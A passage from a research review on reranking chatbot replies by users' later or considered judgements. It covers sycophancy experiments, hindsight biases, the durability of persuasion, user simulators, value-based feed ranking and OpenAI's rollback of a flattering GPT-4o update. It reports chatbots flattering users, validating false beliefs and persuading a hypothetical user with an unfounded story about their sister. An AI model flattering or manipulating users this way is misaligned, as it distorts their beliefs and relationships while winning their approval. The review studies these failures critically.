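The ratings have the same problem as regret. Some conversations count as distorted actions partly because the user complains in them, and those conversations will naturally have low ratings. Users who give ratings are also not typical, and each rating covers a whole conversation rather than one reply.

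The researchers also tested whether an ordinary preference model, a scorer trained to predict which replies people would prefer, would filter out risky replies. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that validated a false belief, passed moral judgement or took over a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and they used best-of-N, which picks the reply with the highest score from N drafts. Choosing from more drafts did not substantially change the share of picked replies that another model classified as disempowering.

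In some of the paper's examples, the scorer gave a higher score to the reply judged worse. In one, an exhausted user who has a report due and hasn't eaten asks the chatbot to decide what they should do. A reply that orders them to stop and eat scores 0.838, while one that gives the same advice but leaves the decision to them scores −0.139. Many people would prefer the first reply too, so the test probably counts some harmless replies as disempowering. Sharma and colleagues also found that the judging model sometimes classified very similar replies differently. But if a reranker with a standard scorer neither favors nor penalizes replies classified as disempowering, it can't be relied on to remove the seriously harmful ones.

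### Flattery over several weeks

Delusions about surveillance are rare, but many users want to hear that they were right in an argument. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, as published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments on this with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

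| Experiment | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% | 10% |

When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Yet participants who read flattering replies rated them 9–15% higher in quality than the other group rated the critical ones. Those who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much.

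The researchers did not ask participants again later, so these are immediate reactions. Hindsight may not expose this change, though, because whether people think they were in the right affects how they judge what happens afterward. If the friend stays away, a person who feels blameless can blame the friend.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, followed users for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either regularly discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no such conversations. The researchers chose topics where agreeing with the user could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

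Users did not come to see through the flattery over twelve conversations. They consistently rated the flattering version as more helpful than the other two, and felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. The analysis suggests this happened partly because the chatbot had come to seem nearly as understanding as the people in their lives.

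If that drop in satisfaction is a harm, it appeared in how users felt about their friends and relatives, so they had no obvious reason to rate the chatbot lower. However, the effect is small, and users were rating each new conversation, not looking back at old advice. They might have judged the first week's replies more harshly if they had reread them at the end.

A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, gives a reason to be careful with the *Science* results. After a single flattering conversation, participants were no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at taking that person's point of view, than after a neutral one. The *Science* experiments had no neutral version, so part of their effect may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise. The full difference in effect still matters when a reranker chooses between a flattering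 draft and a critical one, whichever draft causes it.

### Biases in looking back

Users are biased judges of their own past choices even when no chatbot has misled them. Three classic experiments show different ways this happens.

The first concerns memory. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked people to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, each with a list of good and bad features. Later, they had to say which option each feature had belonged to. They tended to credit the good features to the option they had chosen and the bad ones to the option they had rejected, which psychologists call choice-supportive memory. People would likewise remember advice they followed as better than it was, so hindsight ratings would favour replies that people acted on, and persuasive replies most of all.

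Knowing the outcome causes a different error. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a doctor who decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants judged the decision better if told that the patient had survived than if told that he had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. A single hindsight rating therefore depends partly on luck.

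For a scorer trained on many ratings, ordinary luck mostly averages out, but rare disasters are harder to deal with. If a chatbot tells people they are fine to drive after three drinks, nearly all of them will get home and most may be grateful. As in Christiano's bridge example, the few disasters barely lower the average rating, and some of the people who crash can't give a rating.

The third experiment casts doubt on people's explanations of their own judgements. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap,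 they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising details that only the rejected face had. Wu later found the same effect, called choice blindness, with pieces of text.

A company that tries to detect manipulation by asking users to explain their later verdicts may therefore get sincere explanations that have little to do with the real cause. People care much more about whether to cut off a sister than about which face they choose, so they may well be harder to fool about the decision to cut her off. But important choices also give them a stronger motive to defend what they did.

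### How long the influence lasts

Even if results often fail to correct a distorted judgement, waiting might help by letting the influence wear off. The evidence on this varies widely.

Some changes in belief last. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which rebutted those reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

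Later studies of beneficial change had less consistent results. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor initially corrected common misconceptions better than a textbook passage did, but lost most of its lead within two months. People taught by either method still held more accurate beliefs than a control group. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a guided conversation made people moderately more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the improvement was the same size fourteen days later.

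Political persuasion seems to fade more. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the longest follow-up, which recontacted 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

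These studies don't show that true beliefs last longer than false ones. They differ in subject, measure and length of follow-up, and none planted true and false beliefs about the same subject to see which lasted longer. Costello and colleagues changed beliefs about specific events, which one good piece of evidence can settle. The persuasion experiments changed opinions about policy, and people hear many opposing arguments over ten months. By contrast, someone whose chatbot has told them a story about their sister may never hear her version.

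In the earlier example, the chosen draft was the one of four with the highest B + P, where B is the unaffected judge's verdict and P is the effect of shaping. Suppose P's standard deviation is 0.5 straight after reading, and P then fades at the same rate as these political opinions.

| When the user gives the verdict | Influence remaining | Winner's average P | Winner's average B |
|---|---|---|---|
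| Immediately | 100% | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| After one month | 40% | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| After ten months | 14% | 0.005 | 1.03 |

P is the influence still present when the user gives the verdict. It falls faster than the influence on any one user, because weaker influence also has less effect on which draft wins. After one month the problem is nearly gone. This is an argument for slow ratings over fast ones, and it holds even if users never notice that anything was wrong.

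The calculation assumes that all influence fades equally. If only some replies have lasting effects, a scorer trained on verdicts collected ten months later will favour those replies, because no other effects remain in its data. The rare draft that converts the reader completely would keep its whole advantage. Waiting also removes good influence that fades, so a reply gets no credit for teaching the user something they have since forgotten.

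Acting on a belief can also make it last. A political opinion formed in a nine-minute chat doesn't commit anyone to anything. But if a user believes reply C and sends the angry message, the sister's angry answer then looks like evidence for the story. Neither persuasion experiment tests this case.

### Where hindsight is a good judge

Hindsight works best when the result of the advice arrives soon, the user can see it, and they would interpret it the same way whatever the chatbot had said. Examples include whether a product has a feature, whether a repair worked and whether a hotel had the booking. In these cases, a user's later rating is probably better than their first reaction, and measuring the result directly may be better than either.

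Hindsight is a poor way to check claims about what other people think and feel. Sharma and colleagues found that this was the most common subject of potential false beliefs, ahead of facts about the world, the future and the user's own identity. Hindsight also works poorly for moral verdicts, rare dangers and opportunities the user never took.

Much everyday advice falls between these cases, with results that are hard to detect. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of the advised participants said they had followed the advice. Even for high-stakes advice, the figure was more than 60%. Yet the advised participants' well-being was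 no different from the control group's.

Advice can help some people a lot and harm others, and an average can hide this. But a user whose life is much the same three weeks later has little new information about the advice, and may rate it by how they felt about the conversation. Their hindsight rating would then mostly repeat their immediate reaction.

Delayed feedback would be more informative if evaluators asked users what happened instead of whether the reply was good. If the reply changed a user's beliefs, that would affect a score out of ten more than it would affect answers to "Did you send the message?" or "Are you and your sister still in touch?" A judge who never read the reply could then assess the answers. Users would still have to answer honestly, and someone would still have to decide how much losing touch with a sister counts against the advice.

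## Whether considered judgements can be predicted, and what ranking by them has done

Users may need weeks to find out how advice turned out, but a reranker has only a second or two to choose a reply. It therefore has to predict the user's considered judgement, and most of the benefit of ranking by that judgement is lost if the prediction is poor.

If scores and considered verdicts both follow a normal distribution across the drafts for one message, with a correlation of ρ between them, the highest-scoring of four drafts has an average verdict 1.03ρ standard deviations above a random draft's. A perfect predictor therefore gains 1.03 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.3 gains 0.31. The relevant correlation is the one among drafts for the same message. A predictor that has learned only which users are easy to please may look accurate across a whole dataset, but it gives one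 user's four drafts the same score and can't choose between them.

### Why considered verdicts are scarce

Immediate reactions are plentiful, as with the 50 million logged conversations that Chai Research used. Nobody has considered verdicts in anything like those numbers.

Social media companies have the most experience of asking users for better feedback than clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, point out that survey answers are harder to predict than engagement because they are much rarer. Even so, 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that this can improve retention. But a typical question is "How interested are you in this post?", which users can answer without much reflection.

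Chatbot companies know even less about what happens later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, observe that they rarely learn whether a conversation changed what the user did or helped with the problem. Late verdicts are also hard to use, because the company may have replaced the model by then and because one verdict covers many replies. If a user regrets a month of advice about their sister, the company can't tell from the rating which message caused the harm. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

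The people who answer a follow-up survey are also not a random sample. Suppose 10,000 people receive some advice, and a month later 7,000 would approve of it and 3,000 would not. If 5% of those who approve and 2% of those who don't answer the survey, the company gets 350 approvals and 60 disapprovals. It records 85% approval when the true figure is 70%, and sending more surveys doesn't correct the error.

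For a reranker, the bias does most harm when it affects some replies more than others. A user who believed the persuasive reply C and feels that only the chatbot understood them is probably still using the app when the survey arrives. A user who sent the angry message drafted in reply A and regretted it may have deleted the app. The survey results would then favour reply C even more than users' real later verdicts do.

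### How closely simulated users match real ones

A company that can't collect enough verdicts could try to simulate them. User simulators improved quickly in 2026, mostly because developers want to train and test AI agents without paying people to talk to them.

Simply asking a leading commercial model to play the user works badly. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one AI agent on a benchmark where a user has to supply information along the way. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but with 82.4–84.4% of the users played by three leading models. Developers train those models to be helpful and explicit, and they stay helpful even when playing someone who should be vague, impatient or uncooperative. A simulated judge with this habit might approve of a reply that a real user would misread or ignore.

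Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator on human conversations, including some in which people had reported their private reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply. They also rewarded it for showing 13 habits of real users, such as judging by criteria they never mention. It scored 94.0 on a test of how closely whole conversations resemble human ones, compared with 80.6 for the best commercial model.

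On another benchmark, training improved the model's imitation of how users talk much more than its imitation of how they judge. Its conversation score rose from 48.9 to 75.1, but its score for evaluation and judgement rose only from 64.7 to 69.7, close to the 68 to 69 that the commercial models already scored.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, found a similar split. They rewarded a small model when an AI judge couldn't tell its messages from those of a particular real user. Then 360 people saw a user's history and two possible next messages, one real and one from the model, and tried to pick the real one. In chatbot conversations they picked the model's message 57% of the time, slightly more often than the real one. On Reddit threads they picked it 50% of the time.

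A simulator can sound like a user without predicting what that user will say. When the researchers gave the simulator only a short description of the user's personality, without past messages, it was about as convincing as before but matched the content of the real messages less well. In one example, the real user changed the subject, while every model they tried kept discussing the previous reply. A scorer needs accurate content, because a simulated user who complains in the right tone about a reply the real user would have liked misleads the reranker.

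The most demanding comparison with real behaviour is *USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used 64,729 sessions from 11,010 customers of a large Asian shopping platform. The best simulator in the main comparison was given everything on the customer's screen and their history so far, and it predicted the exact next action 32% of the time. This was hard because the prediction had to name the right product as well as the right kind of action.

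The simulators did better on averages, though not reliably. The platform had once run a live test of two ranking methods and measured how much the click rate changed. Zhao and colleagues reran the test with simulated customers:

| Simulator | Share of the real effect reproduced |
|---|---|
| Best purpose-built simulator | 71% |
| Four other purpose-built simulators | 2% to 30% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 158% |
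| GPT-6-Luna | 215% |

All of them got the direction right, but this was a single test of one pair of methods. If the result holds more widely, a company could use simulated users to decide which of two rerankers is better on average. Reranking itself is harder because it requires choosing for one person at a time.

Zhao and colleagues trained the best simulator with a method that might also work for hindsight ratings. They gave a teacher model a summary of the shopper's intentions based on the whole session, and used that model to guide a student model that had only the session so far. A developer with data on how advice turned out could train a scorer the same way, so that it learned from outcomes but didn't need them to choose a reply.

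*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) covers the longest stretch of time. It generates sequences of events in an invented person's life and has a model play that person in conversations with an assistant. Model judges and human annotators gave the simulated people more than 90 out of 100 on most measures of consistency and naturalness. But these scores don't show that the simulated people look back on their lives as real people would. Duan and colleagues used simulation partly because privacy makes real records spanning several years extremely scarce, which also leaves little to check the simulation against.

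In their results for the assistants, GPT-5 scored 79.5 out of 100 at recognising what users had asked for and 52.2 at recognising needs they had left unsaid. This bears on reflective endorsement because considered verdicts often depend on those needs. Someone who asks for help with an angry message to their sister, for example, probably also wants to keep the relationship.

None of these four projects compared a simulated person's later judgement or welfare with a real person's. The closest check is still Liang and colleagues' comparison of simulated and human shoppers, in a setting where even a weak world model did fairly well. There seems to be no equivalent for personal advice, and the unaffected judge's verdict can't be checked directly because nobody ever gives it.

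### Ranking posts by what people say they want

Ranking a social media feed is much like reranking an AI's draft responses. Researchers have tried ranking real posts by considered preferences, but nobody seems to have tried this with personal advice.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated every tweet, in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

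Milli and colleagues found that the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. The chosen tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left users feeling worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked for them.

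The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, though it may also have reinforced opinions users already held. So when people deliberate for a few seconds, they favour content that is noticeably different from what they click on and reply to, and better by most people's standards.

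The study is weaker evidence about satisfaction. The third feed consisted of tweets that users had already approved of, so it was bound to get high ratings, and nobody used it day after day. The researchers also had each user's actual answers, so they didn't have to predict them. A platform that did would do worse.

The study also can't show whether such a ranking rewards tweets for influencing users. Users rated each tweet after reading it, so a tweet could have earned a higher rating by persuading them. One tweet rarely changes anyone much, so this probably made little difference in a single survey, but it might matter more over a year in which the feed kept selecting for persuasive tweets.

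A later audit suggests why engagement is a poor guide. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. The accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts.

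People tended to like and repost content that fitted their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with theirs. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and so receive more of them, but haven't tested this causally. A like, a reply and a longer conversation may be equally quick reactions, but some are worse substitutes for a considered judgement than others.

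### Ranking by declared values

Instead of predicting a verdict on each item, a system can ask people once what they value and then apply the answer. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, did this with users' own X feeds. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. Each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for every value, and a post's score was

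w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is how strongly the post expresses a value and w is the user's weight for it. A post that strongly expresses caring scores 6 for someone who gives caring a weight of 1, and −6 for someone who gives it −1, if all their other weights are zero.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their feed, one ranked according to a value they held strongly and the other in X's own order. They identified the value-ranked version 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, and the recognition rate was lower, at 63.4%. It was 72.6% for those who moved one slider and 61.5% for those who moved more than one. The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

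These figures show that when a language model and a formula are used to rank a feed by a stated value, people can recognise that value in the result. They may recognise it without endorsing the feed, however, and the main tests did not measure whether people were later glad of what they had read.

The method's weights are fixed before the ranking starts, so a post can't rank higher by changing the reader's values, as it could if it were scored by the reader's later verdict. Relying on the user's judgement from before the reply has the same advantage, but both tend to go out of date.

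The same formula applied to a chatbot might favour reply B for someone who values caring and reply A for someone who values independence. It would catch reply C only if the model labelling the values detected that the story about the sister was unfounded, because a warm, concerned message could score very well on caring even if it were false.

Nineteen values may also be too few. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that reranks X as the user scrolls, using any of 78 values from the research literature. After studies with 12 and 257 people, they concluded that users' needs vary enough to require a library of that size.

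Longer lists don't help people who can't say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe their ideal feed for Bluesky, another social network. An AI interviewer then asked some of them what the feed was for and raised cases they might not have considered, such as how much sarcasm to allow. Others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built after the interview, 29% preferred their first version and 23% had no preference. Those who worked alone split almost evenly.

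This is some of the better evidence that people can be helped to reflect, and that what they first ask for isn't quite what they want. But the interviewer suggested directions and gave examples, and people judged the feeds after hearing them, so comparing before and after can't show whether the interviewer uncovered preferences they already had or supplied new ones. The difference hardly matters for a feed about gardening, but it would matter much more if a chatbot helped a user work out what they "really" want from their family.

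Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, gave 6,488 people personalised recommendations based either on their actual preferences or on the preferences they would ideally have. Those who received the "ideal" recommendations clicked somewhat less, but they felt better off, thought their time better spent and were willing to pay more for the service. This is encouraging for reflective endorsement, and it weakens the assumption that a company must lose money by optimising for it. However, people judged whether they were better off after seeing the recommendations, so the result doesn't show whether the recommendations served their ideals or changed them.

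### What AI companies say they aim for

OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of how training on immediate reactions can affect a chatbot. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flattering and too ready to agree, so OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

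In a longer post a few days later, OpenAI added that the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable test results and released the update. Anderson and colleagues take the rollback as a sign that such failures are not edge cases.

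OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users come to resent, but not with reply C, whose victim is satisfied in the long term. In August 2025 the company wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came to do, and that it also looks at whether they return each day, week or month. Return visits are a slower signal than a thumbs up, but they still measure engagement, and Chai Research optimised for them too.

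Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, comes closer to reflective endorsement. It says that a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation, which is close to the disclosure test for good influence.

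These are aims, and they come without figures for how often users stand by a reply weeks later. The constitution also relies on the model's own judgement of what a person would endorse, rather than on a scorer trained on what people did endorse. The existing measurements are less encouraging, since Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to approve of the risky Claude conversations.

### A proposal to optimise for well-being

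Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to go further and offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that developers train and evaluate for long-term well-being. They argue that preference training works well when a user can judge success at once, as with a summary or a piece of code, but fails when people want help with their relationships or hard decisions. They add that people trust a good mentor or therapist partly because that person will say unwelcome things.

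In that mode, users would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge who does as asked, a collaborator who thinks along with them, or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain its objections, and users could always overrule it. The paper offers this as a response to the charge of paternalism, but acknowledges that defaults and labels can still steer people.

The paper proposes measuring well-being by following up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. The follow-ups would cover regret, progress towards goals, relationships and the accuracy of beliefs, and would include established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Companies would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them. Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that this is noisy and invasive by saying that companies already optimise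 for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits.

They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Features of a single reply** that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective. Someone would first have to show that these features predict outcomes that matter.
- **A model that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out** from the part that has happened so far.
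- **Comparisons of whole conversations** by their results, such as preferring those that end in less regret or greater clarity.

Any reranker could use the second kind, and there is already good evidence that the design works. Hackenburg and colleagues built their persuasion scorer in much the same way, to predict changes of opinion. Such a scorer could protect users or manipulate them, depending on which outcome it learns to predict.

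That makes the choice of outcome critical, and two of the paper's suggestions, regret and clarity, are risky. A user who believes reply C feels little regret and a great deal of clarity, because the quarrel finally makes sense to them. The accuracy of their beliefs is a much better measure, because a follow-up could compare what they now think of their sister with what is known about her. Anderson and colleagues also want explicit limits on manipulation instead of hoping that a well-being score will discourage it, but they don't explain how a system would detect it.

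Luettgau and colleagues' result suggests that one conversation barely moves general well-being scales. If one version of a chatbot did raise well-being by 0.02 standard deviations more than another, a company would need about 39,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could run that test to choose between two versions of a product, but not to choose each reply. The reranker would therefore still depend on predictions that nobody had checked for individual replies.
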